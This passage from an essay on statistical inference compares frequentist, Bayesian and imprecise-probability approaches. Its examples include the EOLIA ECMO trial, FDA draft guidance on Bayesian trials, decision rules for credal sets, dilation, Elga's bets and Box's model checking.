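The second dataset is the more interesting test because a frequentist who mechanically applied the usual 0.05 threshold would have announced a finding. It covered 13 people with a history of post-traumatic stress disorder and was used to test whether those with more activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain, also reported more stress. The correlation was 0.56, with a p-value of 0.047, but both frequentist teams declined to draw a firm conclusion. Daniël Lakens and Christian Hennig said the p-value needed a correction for multiple tests because the original researchers had examined several questionnaires. Richard Morey and Saskia Homer said that 13 people were too few to check the assumptions. The Bayesian team that calculated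 a Bayes factor got 3.9 in favour of a positive correlation and called this modest support. All four teams again reached the same overall conclusion.

This is some evidence for Jeffreys's view, but not much. Hennig noted in the discussion afterwards that both datasets were weak enough for everyone to avoid a firm conclusion, and Morey observed that none of the analysts had a stake in the answers. The organisers deliberately avoided asking whether pregnant women should take cetirizine. An analyst can call the data inconclusive, but a pregnant woman with hay fever still either takes the drug or doesn't, and two people who agree that the data are inconclusive can give her opposite advice.

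Although the teams agreed about the data, they still disagreed about methods and went on to exchange more than forty emails about p-values, priors and stopping rules.

### Other choices that analysts make

Lakens suggested in those emails that results might vary more within each school than between schools. The two datasets offer some support for this. For the amygdala data, the usual correlation gave a p-value of 0.047, but a rank correlation gave 0.062, and Gelman found that taking logarithms first also made the result non-significant. A frequentist who follows the 5% rule could therefore reach either verdict, depending on the analysis chosen.

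The Bayesian analysis of cetirizine was just as sensitive, although neither result was strong enough to matter. With a prior that allowed the drug to raise or lower the rate of birth defects, the Bayes factor was 1.6 in favour of no difference. When the same team analysed the same data with a narrower prior that allowed only an increase, it was 1.8 in favour of harm.

The choice that most obviously affected what to do was how large a difference to accept. Lakens and Hennig tested whether they could rule out a rise of ten percentage points in birth defects. They could, at any conventional error rate, so by that criterion the drug is safe. But they expected a proper cost-benefit analysis to show that even a five-point rise was unacceptable, and their 95% interval extended to six points. Their conclusion changed from "clear evidence" of safety to "inconclusive" even though they kept the same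 statistical framework.

Larger datasets allow many more such choices. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same records to investigate whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89, a slight difference in the other direction, to 2.93, and 20 teams found a statistically significant bias. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The comparison with van Dongen and colleagues is loose, since the red-card data were observational and far more complicated. Still, when analysts disagree about data like these, a reader should probably check which variables they adjusted for before checking whether they used Bayesian methods.

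### A trial of artificial oxygenation

In 2018 doctors had to decide how to interpret EOLIA, a trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it. The trial randomly assigned 249 patients with very severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, to early ECMO (124 patients) or to conventional ventilation with ECMO available as a rescue treatment (125 patients). After 60 days, 35% of the early ECMO group had died, compared with 46% of the other group.

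The investigators designed the trial of early ECMO to detect a fall in mortality from 60% to 40%, but it stopped early for futility. They reported that mortality was not significantly lower with early ECMO (p = 0.09). One editorial concluded that routine ECMO was not superior to keeping it as a rescue treatment, while another said that ECMO "probably has some benefit in this context". Both were responding to the same frequentist analysis, so their disagreement did not require different statistical frameworks.

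Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues reanalysed the trial using Bayesian methods in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability* (2018). They chose priors to represent the range of opinion among specialists, and described the strength of each by comparing it to an imaginary earlier trial. They also built a prior from three real earlier studies. The table gives the resulting probabilities that early ECMO reduces mortality at all, and that it does so by at least 2, 10 or 20 percentage points from a baseline of 46%.

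| Prior | Equivalent earlier evidence | Any benefit | At least 2 points | At least 10 points | At least 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strongly sceptical | 264 patients, no difference | 88% | 78% | 13% | 0% |
| sceptical | 100 patients, no difference | 93% | 86% | 30% | 0% |
| minimally informative | almost none | 96% | 92% | 53% | 2% |
| moderately enthusiastic | 264 patients, risk of death 22% lower | 99% | 97% | 51% | 0% |
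| strongly enthusiastic | 100 patients, risk of death 33% lower | 99% | 98% | 65% | 2% |
| earlier studies | three studies at full weight | 99% | 98% | 79% | 4% |

A Bayesian analysis with the minimally informative prior hardly changes the reported numbers. The 95% interval for the relative risk of death with early ECMO was 0.55 to 1.04 in the frequentist analysis and 0.56 to 1.04 in the Bayesian one. The 96% probability of benefit is also close to what the two-sided p-value of 0.09 already implied, because with a nearly flat prior the probability that a treatment has no benefit is roughly the one-sided p-value, here 0.045. But "not significantly lower" and "a 96% probability of benefit" sound like different findings, and a reader who saw only the first might well act differently from one who saw only the second.

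### Which decisions about ECMO survive every prior?

A doctor who would use early ECMO whenever it is more likely than not to save lives can use it under all six priors. So can a doctor who requires a 75% probability that it lowers mortality by at least two percentage points, which Goligher and colleagues equate with about 500 lives a year in the United States. A doctor who would accept the burdens of ECMO only if it probably lowered mortality by 20 points should refuse it under every prior.

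Between these extremes, the decision depends on the prior. A doctor who requires a reduction of at least ten points to be more likely than not would reject early ECMO under the two sceptical priors and use it under the other four, though two of those only just meet the requirement. The prior also matters if the doctor weighs average benefits against burdens, because the median estimates of the reduction run from 5.6 points for the strongest sceptic to 13.6 for someone who relies on the earlier studies. The doctor would use early ECMO under every prior if its costs and complications seemed as bad as three extra deaths per hundred patients, but only under some priors if they seemed as bad as ten.

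The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of prior. Replacing the most sceptical prior with the most favourable one raises the probability that early ECMO has some benefit by 11 percentage points. Requiring a benefit of 20 points, rather than any benefit at all, lowers the probability by at least 88 points under every prior. Statisticians cannot supply this threshold. Goligher and colleagues say that routine use of early ECMO "remains a matter of judgment", which has to account for long-term disability, cost and adverse events, none of which their analysis covered.

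"Every prior" here means every prior in the table, and each of those gives benefit at least an even chance. A doctor could instead have expected early ECMO to do harm. A rough calculation from the published interval suggests that, to end up undecided about benefit, this doctor would have had to expect early ECMO to raise the risk of death by about a quarter, with as much confidence as a 264-patient trial would justify. Goligher and colleagues already regard their strongest sceptic as near the limit of what is reasonable, because no modern ECMO trial of that size had found no difference.

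More troublingly, none of the priors gives special weight to "no effect". Suppose a doctor gives that hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and spreads the rest according to the sceptical prior. By the same rough calculation, the probability of benefit falls from 93% to about 55%. Whether such a prior is reasonable is the same question as in the earlier dispute about null values.

Another weakness of the reanalysis is that Goligher and colleagues chose their priors after seeing the results, although they kept the trial's original outcome and covered a wide range of opinion. A drug company that did this would have an incentive to find a prior that favored its drug, and regulators have to plan for that.

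### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide whether to approve a drug, so it cannot leave the standard of evidence to each reader. In January 2026 it published draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), on trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis. The guidance is not binding, and *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), a newsletter from the trade publication Clinical Leader, still called it a draft in June.

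A company running a frequentist trial must normally keep the chance of declaring an ineffective drug effective to 2.5% across all the main outcomes together. A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if the posterior probability that the benefit exceeds some amount *a* is greater than some level *c*. The draft describes three ways of choosing *a* and *c*.

One option is to set *c*, the posterior probability of benefit a trial must reach, so that the trial keeps the frequentist error rate. In a simple trial with a flat prior, this means setting *c* at 97.5%, and the same drugs then pass or fail under both Bayesian and frequentist analyses. A drug trial with EOLIA's results would fail under both, since its posterior probability of benefit would be only 96%. The FDA suggests this approach for trials that use Bayesian calculations to manage a complicated design rather than to bring in outside evidence.

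Another approach is to take the posterior probability at face value and ask whether the remaining chance that the drug doesn't work is small enough. Here the choice of standard can change the decision. With a prior based on earlier studies, early ECMO had a 99% probability of benefit, which would pass a 97.5% threshold that the trial's own data did not meet. But two of the three earlier studies were not randomised, and the FDA notes that borrowing from such studies usually relies on more assumptions, and less plausible ones.

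The last approach sets the threshold by weighing benefits against risks. In its fullest form, it assigns one loss to approving an ineffective drug and another to rejecting an effective one, then minimises the expected loss, as the coin's owner did.

Whichever approach a company uses, it must choose the prior before the trial and justify it with evidence, including any that points against the drug. According to Ji (2026) in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, the central message is that companies may use Bayesian methods but must meet these demands for justification. The FDA says a sceptical prior may be appropriate when several closely related drugs have failed. It also asks companies to plan for results that conflict with the prior, and to simulate what would happen if the drug had no effect in the patients under study.

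Error rates still matter when the FDA agrees not to hold a trial to the 2.5% limit, but for these trials the draft suggests simulating the proportion of drugs that pass that would work, instead of the proportion of ineffective drugs that would pass. Companies can repeat the simulation with other priors, including pessimistic ones, to see how often they would be wrong if the prior used in their analysis is mistaken.

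The hardest judgement is how much outside evidence to use. The FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection, in 2022 after the main analysis of its final trial borrowed data from an earlier trial of the same product. Borrowing requires more care when a company has tested a drug in adults and wants approval for children. If the adult results counted in full, they would often meet the criterion for success on their own, and the children's trial could hardly change the conclusion. The FDA therefore often expects companies to discount the adult data. One way is to mix a prior based on the adults with a vague one, so that the adult results have less influence if the children respond differently. This mixture has the same form as a contaminated prior, and the FDA considers choosing the weights the main difficulty.

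## Choosing with a set of probabilities instead of one

The FDA's mixture combines rival priors into one by giving each a weight, but the weights are hard to justify. An analyst with no good reason to choose particular weights can keep the priors separate and treat the whole set as their state of belief.

Mixing probabilities can also destroy a judgment that everyone shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes two people who both think two events are independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. An equal mixture of their opinions gives each event a probability of 1/2, but it gives both events together a probability of 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence would require. Anyone who adopts the mixture has to treat one event as evidence for the other, which neither person does.

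### Beliefs as ranges

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent a state of belief. The philosopher Isaac Levi based a theory of rational choice on credal sets in the 1970s and 1980s, and the statistician Peter Walley gave them a general mathematical treatment in 1991.

An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that any member of the set gives it. Likewise, an act's lower and upper expectations are the lowest and highest expected payoffs that any member gives it. Walley interpreted these expectations as buying and selling prices. If the probability of rain lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains has a lower expectation of 0.3 and an upper expectation of 0.7. A person with these beliefs would buy the ticket for less than 0.3 and sell it for more than 0.7, but need not trade at any price in between.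 Someone with a single probability of 0.5 would buy at 0.49 and sell at 0.51.

The person updates each probability in the set separately, as in robust Bayesian analysis, and drops any that gave the observed data zero probability. But the set means something different than it does in robust analysis. Levi distinguished people who have a precise probability but cannot identify it from people whose belief is itself indeterminate, and he thought indeterminate belief was the more interesting case. People with indeterminate beliefs have no true prior somewhere in the set, and they still have to act when its members disagree.

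Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example is the best-known reason to think such beliefs exist. The urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability can explain both preferences, because if red is more probable than blue, then "red or yellow" is more probable than "blue or yellow". A credal set can explain them if people compare bets by their lower expectations. The probability of blue runs from 0 to 2/3, so the lower expectation of a bet that pays 1 is 1/3 on red and 0 on blue, and it is 2/3 on "blue or yellow" and 1/3 on "red or yellow". A rival explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having some advantage over them, and a single probability can accommodate that suspicion.

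### Three tickets on the weather

Suppose a person whose probability of rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 can choose one of three tickets. Ticket A pays 1 if it rains, B pays 1 if it stays dry, and C pays 0.45 either way. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, compares three rules using almost the same example, with a slightly wider probability range and a sure payment of 0.4.

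Γ-maximin chooses the act with the highest lower expectation, where Γ is the set of distributions. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave economists a theory of this rule in 1989. A and B both have a lower expectation of 0.3 and C's is higher, so Γ-maximin picks C.

E-admissibility is Levi's rule, although I. J. Good had suggested something similar in 1952. It permits an act only if the act has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. A has the highest expected value when the probability of rain is above 0.5, and B does when it is below 0.5. C never does, because the better of A and B is always worth at least 0.5. E-admissibility therefore permits A and B and forbids C, the only ticket that Γ-maximin recommends.

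Maximality, which Walley favoured, rejects an act only if one particular alternative has a higher expectation under every probability in the set. A is worse than C when rain is unlikely, and B is worse than C when rain is likely, so neither beats C under every probability. Maximality therefore permits all three tickets.

C looks less attractive if the person can toss a fair coin to choose between A and B. If the probability of rain is p, the toss is worth ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5, which is more than C's 0.45 for every p in the set.

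| Choice | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| coin toss between A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The last column is for minimax regret, which means choosing the act whose largest possible shortfall, or regret, is smallest, as the coin's owner considered doing. For example, if the probability of rain is 0.3, B is worth 0.7 and A only 0.3, so A's regret is 0.4. A person following minimax regret would choose C among the three tickets, or the coin toss if it is available.

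| Rule | Choices among A, B and C | Choices if a coin toss is also available |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | C | the toss |
| minimax regret | C | the toss |
| E-admissibility | A, B | A, B, the toss |
| maximality | A, B, C | A, B, the toss |

No rule permits C once the toss is available. E-admissibility and maximality now agree, as they must by a theorem of Walley's: the two rules always permit the same acts if people may randomise among their options as they like and the credal set is convex and includes its endpoints. Schervish and colleagues show that the rules can still differ when some of the endpoints are missing, but this will affect few practical decisions. So maximality permits C without the toss mostly because it compares C with one rival at a time, and anyone who has a coin should give that permission little weight.

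The coin toss also exposes a weakness in Γ-maximin. The rule ranks C above A and above B, yet it ranks a toss between A and B above C. This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that someone who prefers C to each of two prizes also prefer C to a lottery between them. The toss is worth 0.5 only if the person keeps whichever prize it gives. But once the coin has landed and the person holds A, say, the lower expectation is back to 0.3, and Γ-maximin recommends swapping A for C and even paying up to 0.15 to do so.

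Minimax regret has a different weakness, in that its ranking of two acts can depend on which other acts are available. If only A and C are available, A's worst regret is 0.15 (when the probability of rain is 0.3) and C's is 0.25 (when it is 0.7), so the rule selects A. Adding B raises A's worst regret to 0.40, and the rule switches to C. E-admissibility also depends on which acts are available, since it permits C only when B is missing. Γ-maximin doesn't, because it scores each act independently of the alternatives.

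*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules on six bets about a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Γ-maximin selects one bet, E-admissibility permits three, maximality four and interval dominance five. Interval dominance rejects an act only if some rival's lower expectation exceeds the act's upper expectation. This is too lenient, because it keeps a bet that pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, even though another bet, which pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, has a higher expectation at every probability in the range.

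Troffaes does not pick a best rule, but notes that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance permit fewer acts as beliefs become more precise, whereas Γ-maximin usually selects a single act even in complete ignorance. That makes Γ-maximin convenient, but it judges each act only by the member of the set least favourable to it. Suppose a doctor applied it to the six priors for EOLIA and thought the burdens of ECMO as bad as ten extra deaths per hundred patients. The doctor would refuse ECMO because it would prevent only about six deaths per hundred under the most sceptical prior, and the other five priors would not affect the decision.

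The coin's owner can apply the same rules. In the first table of priors, the probability of fairness after three heads in twelve tosses ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. The worst expected loss is 0.83 for keeping the coin and about 1.6 for replacing it. The owner therefore keeps the coin under Γ-maximin, which for losses means choosing the act with the smallest worst expected loss, and also under minimax regret. E-admissibility and maximality permit either act, as they always do when there are only two acts and each has the lower expected loss under some probability in the set.

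Robust analysis gave no recommendation to the owner whose range was 0.17 to 0.21. Γ-maximin narrowly favours replacing the coin, 0.826 against 0.828. Minimax regret favours replacement more clearly, because keeping the coin is at most 0.14 worse than replacing it, while replacing it is at most 0.03 worse than keeping it. Even an owner who distrusts both rules can see that the choice makes little difference.

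### When information widens the range

A person with a credal set can become less certain after learning something, no matter what they learn. Let X be the event that a fair coin lands heads, and let Y be an unrelated event whose probability is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A friend who knows whether each event happened tells the person only whether they match, meaning that both happened or neither did.

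Suppose a member of the set gives Y a probability of y. A match then has a probability of ½y + ½(1 − y), which is 1/2 for every y. The probability that X and Y both happened is ½y, so by Bayes' theorem the probability of heads given a match is ½y ÷ ½ = y. Given a mismatch, it is 1 − y. Since y ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the set, the probability of heads goes from exactly 1/2 before the report to anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 after either report.

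This is dilation in its strict sense, where the range widens whichever outcome is observed. It conflicts with the result that, for a Bayesian with one prior, free information is always worth having before a decision, or at least never harmful. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) traces that result to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good.

A Γ-maximin agent may pay to avoid hearing the friend's report. Suppose the agent can have either a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads or a sure 0.4. With no report, the ticket is worth exactly 0.5 and the agent takes it. After either report, the ticket's lower expectation is 0.1, so the agent takes the 0.4. An agent who foresees this would pay up to 0.1 to stop the friend from reporting.

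Yet no member of the set thinks the report harmful. A Bayesian with y = 0.9 would take the ticket after a match and the sure 0.4 after a mismatch, and would expect 0.65 overall instead of 0.5. A Bayesian with y = 0.1 would do the reverse and also expect 0.65. If y is between 0.4 and 0.6, the report makes no difference, because the ticket remains at least as good as the sure payment. The loss comes entirely from how Γ-maximin combines the members' opinions. After each report, it values the ticket using the most pessimistic member's probability, and that member is different after a match than after a mismatch.

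The philosopher Roger White objected in 2010 to the beliefs themselves. A person who knows that their probability of heads will soon be 0.1 to 0.9, whatever the friend reports, seems unjustified in holding it at exactly 1/2 now. In White's example, the coin's faces are painted over. One side has a statement the person knows nothing about written on it, and the other has its negation. Such a person surely learns nothing about heads from seeing which side landed up.

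James Joyce, a philosopher who defends credal sets, answers by comparing the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The range from 0.1 to 0.9 only summarizes those opinions. It is the same after a match or a mismatch, even though each member's opinion depends on which occurred. The member who puts heads at 0.9 after a match puts it at 0.1 after a mismatch. Each member's current probability of 1/2 is the average of the probabilities that member expects to hold later, as White's principle requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a group of people who all start at 1/2 and end up far apart because they disagreed about Y, without anyone having done anything unreasonable.

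Pedersen and Wheeler argue in *Demystifying Dilation* that the information is relevant. X is independent of Y, but it is independent of the match only for members with y exactly 1/2. A match is evidence for heads to anyone who thinks Y likely, and evidence against heads to anyone who thinks Y unlikely. Pedersen and Wheeler prove that dilation occurs only if every possible result is evidence for the event under some members and evidence against it under others. So dilation cannot happen to someone who knows that the event is independent of what they are about to learn.

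These replies are convincing about belief. A person who has no idea whether the evidence points towards heads or away from it ought to be less sure than before. But the replies don't help Γ-maximin, which evaluates each option only by the bottom of its range and so ignores the differences behind the range that Joyce's defence relies on. An agent who uses E-admissibility is better placed, because the rule permits both the ticket and the 0.4 after either report. The agent can decide beforehand to take the ticket whatever the friend reports, and then do so, without needing to pay the friend to stay silent, although the rule also permits switching to the 0.4.

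*Divisive conditioning* (1997) found that dilation persists in certain robust Bayesian models no matter how large the sample gets.

### Starting from complete ignorance

A person who knows nothing about a coin might try to represent this with every possible prior. Suppose the coin is either fair or lands heads a quarter of the time. The credal set is then vacuous, meaning it contains every probability of fairness from 0 to 1. Observing three heads in twelve tosses divides every member's odds on fairness by 4.8. But odds that range from zero to infinity still do so after being divided by 4.8, so the probabilities still range from 0 to 1, and they would after a million more tosses.

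Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Levi was already discussing it in 1980. It occurs even if the owner removes the completely certain members, 0 and 1, and keeps everything in between. However much data the owner collects, some remaining member will barely change.

Walley was unmoved by this objection. He thought a vacuous set was a trivial model of a trivial state of mind and shouldn't be expected to be useful, but that learning from evidence works well with nearly vacuous sets. The coin example supports him. If the owner allows any prior probability of fairness from 0.01 to 0.99, the range is still 0.002 to 0.95 after twelve tosses with three heads. After 48 tosses with twelve heads, the likelihood ratio against fairness is about 530 and the top of the range is 0.16, so replacing the coin is the better choice under every probability in the set. If the owner allows priors from 0.0001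 to 0.9999, it takes 84 tosses with the same proportion of heads to reach that point.

So the owner can be very open-minded and still learn, but has to choose a cut-off, which determines how much data is enough. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to drop members of the set once they have predicted the data much worse than others. After the 48 tosses, a member that gave fairness a probability of 1 has predicted the data about 530 times worse than one that gave bias a probability of 1, so the owner might reasonably drop it. But this abandons updating member by member, and nobody has yet worked out exactly how it should work.

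### Elga's pair of bets

One can attribute both difficulties to unusual sets of probabilities or to one cautious rule. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues more generally that a perfectly rational person always assigns a single probability to every claim, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on a set.

The argument uses two bets, one offered immediately after the other. A "dry" bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. A "rain" bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. The person knows that both offers are coming, will learn nothing about the weather in between, and cares only about money. Elga's probability range is 0.1 to 0.8, but the argument works equally well with the range for the three tickets.

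| Bets accepted | Expected gain if rain has probability 0.3 | Expected gain if rain has probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| dry bet only | 7.50 | −2.50 |
| rain bet only | −2.50 | 7.50 |
| both | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever the weather. A person with a single probability of rain cannot make this mistake. The dry bet is worth taking if that probability is below 0.6, and the rain bet if it is above 0.4, so at least one is always worth taking. But a person whose range is 0.3 to 0.7 may find each bet favourable at some probabilities in the range and unfavourable at others. E-admissibility and maximality then make each bet optional, so the person may refuse both. A Γ-maximin agent who considers the bets one at a time has to refuse both, because the lowest expected value of each across the range is −$2.50.

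Elga's person loses nothing and only passes up a certain gain, so this differs from the familiar complaint that somebody can drain an incoherent person's money. Schervish and colleagues prove that none of the three rules requires a person to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. If such bets together lost money in every possible outcome, each member of the set would expect their sum to be negative, and would therefore expect at least one of the bets to lose money. But the rules require a bet only when every member considers it at least as good as not betting.

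Elga considers several ways to forbid refusing both bets. One is to act on the midpoint of the range. Someone whose probability that a stranger will pull toothpaste from a bag ranges from 10% to 80% would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it happens at exactly $45. Elga argues that evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 45% is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45. Another way is to let each choice narrow the range, so that a person who has refused the bet on dry weather becomes confident of rain. Under this rule, someone who puts on a rain poncho should expect rain and someone who puts on a suede jacket should not, even though their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

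A more natural answer is for the agent to look ahead. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that this rescues Γ-maximin, crediting the point to Teddy Seidenfeld and to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. An agent who has taken the dry bet will also take the rain bet, because a sure $5 is better than a lower expectation of −$2.50, and an agent who has refused the dry bet will refuse the rain bet too. Foreseeing this, the agent treats the first choice as one between $5 and nothing, and takes both bets. Elga adds that the same rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as it did with the friend's report. Many would think this drawback outweighs the benefit of handling the two bets correctly.

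Looking ahead helps E-admissibility and maximality less, because the later choice is optional and the person cannot be sure of making it well. They could instead choose a whole plan at the outset. Accepting both bets is better than accepting neither under every probability in the set, so every rule in this section excludes the plan to refuse both. Pedersen and Wheeler accuse Elga of confusing a choice of plan with a series of separate choices, which only a person with a single probability can treat as the same problem.

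Elga anticipated the appeal to plans, and he questions why a rational person must keep to them. He imagines Sally, who has refused the dry bet and is now considering the rain bet. She faces the same possible gains and losses as someone who was never offered the dry bet, and that person can refuse the rain bet without being irrational. Since Sally cares only about money, Elga sees no reason why refusing should be irrational for her. He finds "Don't break plans!" no more plausible as a basic rule of reason than "Don't break mirrors!"

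Some philosophers reply that people who keep to their plans do better by their own standards, which is a reason to be such a person. This old disagreement also arises for people with precise probabilities. In practice it often doesn't matter, because a person who can sign an instruction to accept both bets has no later choice to get wrong. The difficulty is serious for someone who cannot commit in advance.

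Levi accepted the conclusion. He thought a rational person need not rely on the same member of the set for both choices, and that requiring this would make probability judgements too rigid. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also defend rules that allow both refusals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that Elga's reasoning would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable. A person who cannot rank two careers may make a series of reasonable choices between them and end up with less of everything, but few would conclude that every pair of careers must have a precise exchange rate.

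On balance, Elga's bets are a strong argument against taking choices one at a time with a permissive rule, but a weak one for having a single probability, because anyone who adds up the two offers before answering can get the $5. Carr (2019) instead argues that precise probabilities, combined with uncertainty about what the evidence supports, can do everything that imprecise ones do. If so, credal sets are unnecessary, even if harmless. But a person would then need a probability for each view of what the evidence supports, and the set was meant to avoid weights of that kind.

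### Disagreements that do not fit in the set

A credal set can include any number of rival priors, but it cannot represent the view of a frequentist, who rejects priors. The tosser's stopping rule changes the frequentist's verdict on the coin but not the posteriors in the owner's set. Jeffreys's priors do depend on the stopping rule, but adding them would still not represent the frequentist's view, because they produce a probability that the coin is fair, which a frequentist would not assign.

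Including every prior in the set is a poor way to represent a frequentist's refusal to name one. The result is the vacuous set, whose range of probabilities for the coin being fair stays the same after any number of tosses, whereas a frequentist can reject fairness after twelve.

The members of the set can also share a mistaken assumption, such as that the tosses are independent. If the tosser tends to repeat the same flick of the thumb, every posterior in the set is unreliable, and a narrow range would only make the person using it more confident in the wrong figure.

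## Box's proposal: test the model before trusting the posterior

The coin's owner cannot use Bayes' theorem to detect a mistaken assumption that every posterior shares. George Box thought statistics needed a separate step for finding such faults. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), he proposed that analysts first use a frequentist test to check whether the model could plausibly have produced the data, and rely on the posterior only if the model passes.

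Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, called the two steps criticism and estimation. Criticism compares the data with what one would expect if the model were true. In estimation, one assumes for the moment that the model is true and infers the unknown quantities from the data. Box thought frequentist methods were right for criticism and Bayesian methods for estimation, and that the schools had quarrelled because each wanted one method for both.

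### Two factors of one distribution

Box counted the prior as part of the model. A model M therefore gives a joint distribution for the data y and the unknown quantity θ:

p(y, θ | M) = p(y | θ, M) · p(θ | M)

The rules of probability allow the analyst to split the same distribution the other way:

p(y, θ | M) = p(θ | y, M) · p(y | M), where p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

The factor p(θ | y, M) is the posterior, which Box used for estimation. The other factor, p(y | M), is the prior predictive distribution. It gives the probability of each possible dataset, averaged over the prior, so the analyst can calculate it before collecting any data.

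Once the data arrive, the analyst adds up the predictive probabilities of all datasets no more probable than the one observed. A very small total means that data this improbable would rarely occur if the model were correct. The analyst can do the same with a single feature of the data, such as the longest run of tails, to look for a particular fault.

In Box's example, θ is the chance of success in each of ten trials. The prior is a beta distribution with mean 0.2 and weight 20, so it counts for about as much as twenty earlier trials with four successes. The predictive probabilities are:

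| Successes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.163 | 0.261 | 0.245 | 0.170 | 0.095 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0013 |

Suppose three trials succeed. The only more probable outcomes were one success and two successes, so the check adds up the probabilities of all the other outcomes and gives 0.49. (Box prints 0.42, but the sum is 0.49.) The model passes, and the posterior mean is 7/30, or 0.23.

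If eight trials succeed, the check gives 0.0013, which discredits the model and especially its prior. The posterior mean is then 0.4, far from both the prior's 0.2 and the observed 0.8. An analyst who skipped the check would be about 99% sure that the chance of success was below 0.6, and nothing in the posterior would suggest a problem. Anyone who draws the curves can see the conflict in this example, but Box pointed out that such a conflict would be much less obvious in a complicated model.

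A prior can carry so much weight that θ is almost certain to be 0.2. Box's example was a five-sided spinning top that looks properly balanced. The posterior then stays at 0.2 whatever the result of ten spins, but the predictive distribution becomes the ordinary binomial distribution for θ = 0.2, and the check becomes the standard significance test of that value. Eight successes now give a p-value of 0.00008. Box considered this the most satisfactory justification for significance tests, because they can discredit a prior that Bayes' theorem would leave unchanged.

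### Why not leave criticism to Bayes' theorem?

A Bayesian can also judge models by giving each a prior probability and calculating its posterior. Box objected that this only ranks the models somebody has thought of. Suppose three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The third looks almost certain. But if a fourth model that nobody considered is a thousand times more probable given the data than the other three together, including it would cut the third model's probability to about 0.001. Checking the third model on its own might have shown that it fitted the data badly, and the pattern of the misfit might have suggested the fourth.

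The same thing happens to the owner who allows only for chances of heads of 1/2 and 1/4 when the true chance is 40%. After 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, an owner who began with even odds will favour 1/2 by more than 10¹⁴ to 1. Yet the predictive probability of a result at least this improbable, averaged over both hypotheses, is less than one in a billion. The posterior favours 1/2 so strongly because 1/4 fits the data much worse, though both fit badly.

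In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) explain that Bayesian updating generally behaves this way when every available hypothesis is false. A hypothesis's divergence from the truth measures how much worse it predicts an observation, on average, than the true distribution does. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, however large that is. For this coin, the divergence is 0.020 for fairness and 0.054 for a probability of one quarter.

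Adding a hypothesis called "none of the above" doesn't solve the problem. The analyst would need to say how probable the data are under that hypothesis, and Gelman and Shalizi note that the answer could substantially change the other hypotheses' probabilities.

At a series of seminars in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1981, Box argued about this with Lindley, who held that statistical inference rests on probability alone. In *Some Philosophies of Inference and Modelling* (1981), Leonard reports that the participants agreed that checking a model requires a different kind of reasoning from drawing conclusions within it, but disagreed about whether that reasoning should be Bayesian. Leonard wanted a prior over all possible distributions of the data, so that no discovery would be ruled out in advance. This would help the owner whose coin lands heads 40% of the time. But Gelman and Shalizi reply that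 even very flexible models have assumptions built in, often including some form of independence, and that a prior over everything compatible with our knowledge would be unworkable. In 2000, John Nelder objected to Lindley more bluntly that people can be "coherent and wrong".

### The stopping rule returns

Box's check depends on results that did not occur, which the likelihood principle forbids. Box answered that the principle applies only to estimation, where the model is taken as true and the likelihood contains all the information the data provide about θ. An analyst who doubts the model has to ask whether it was likely to produce such data at all, which means comparing them with other data it could have produced. George Barnard had made much the same distinction in his argument with Savage.

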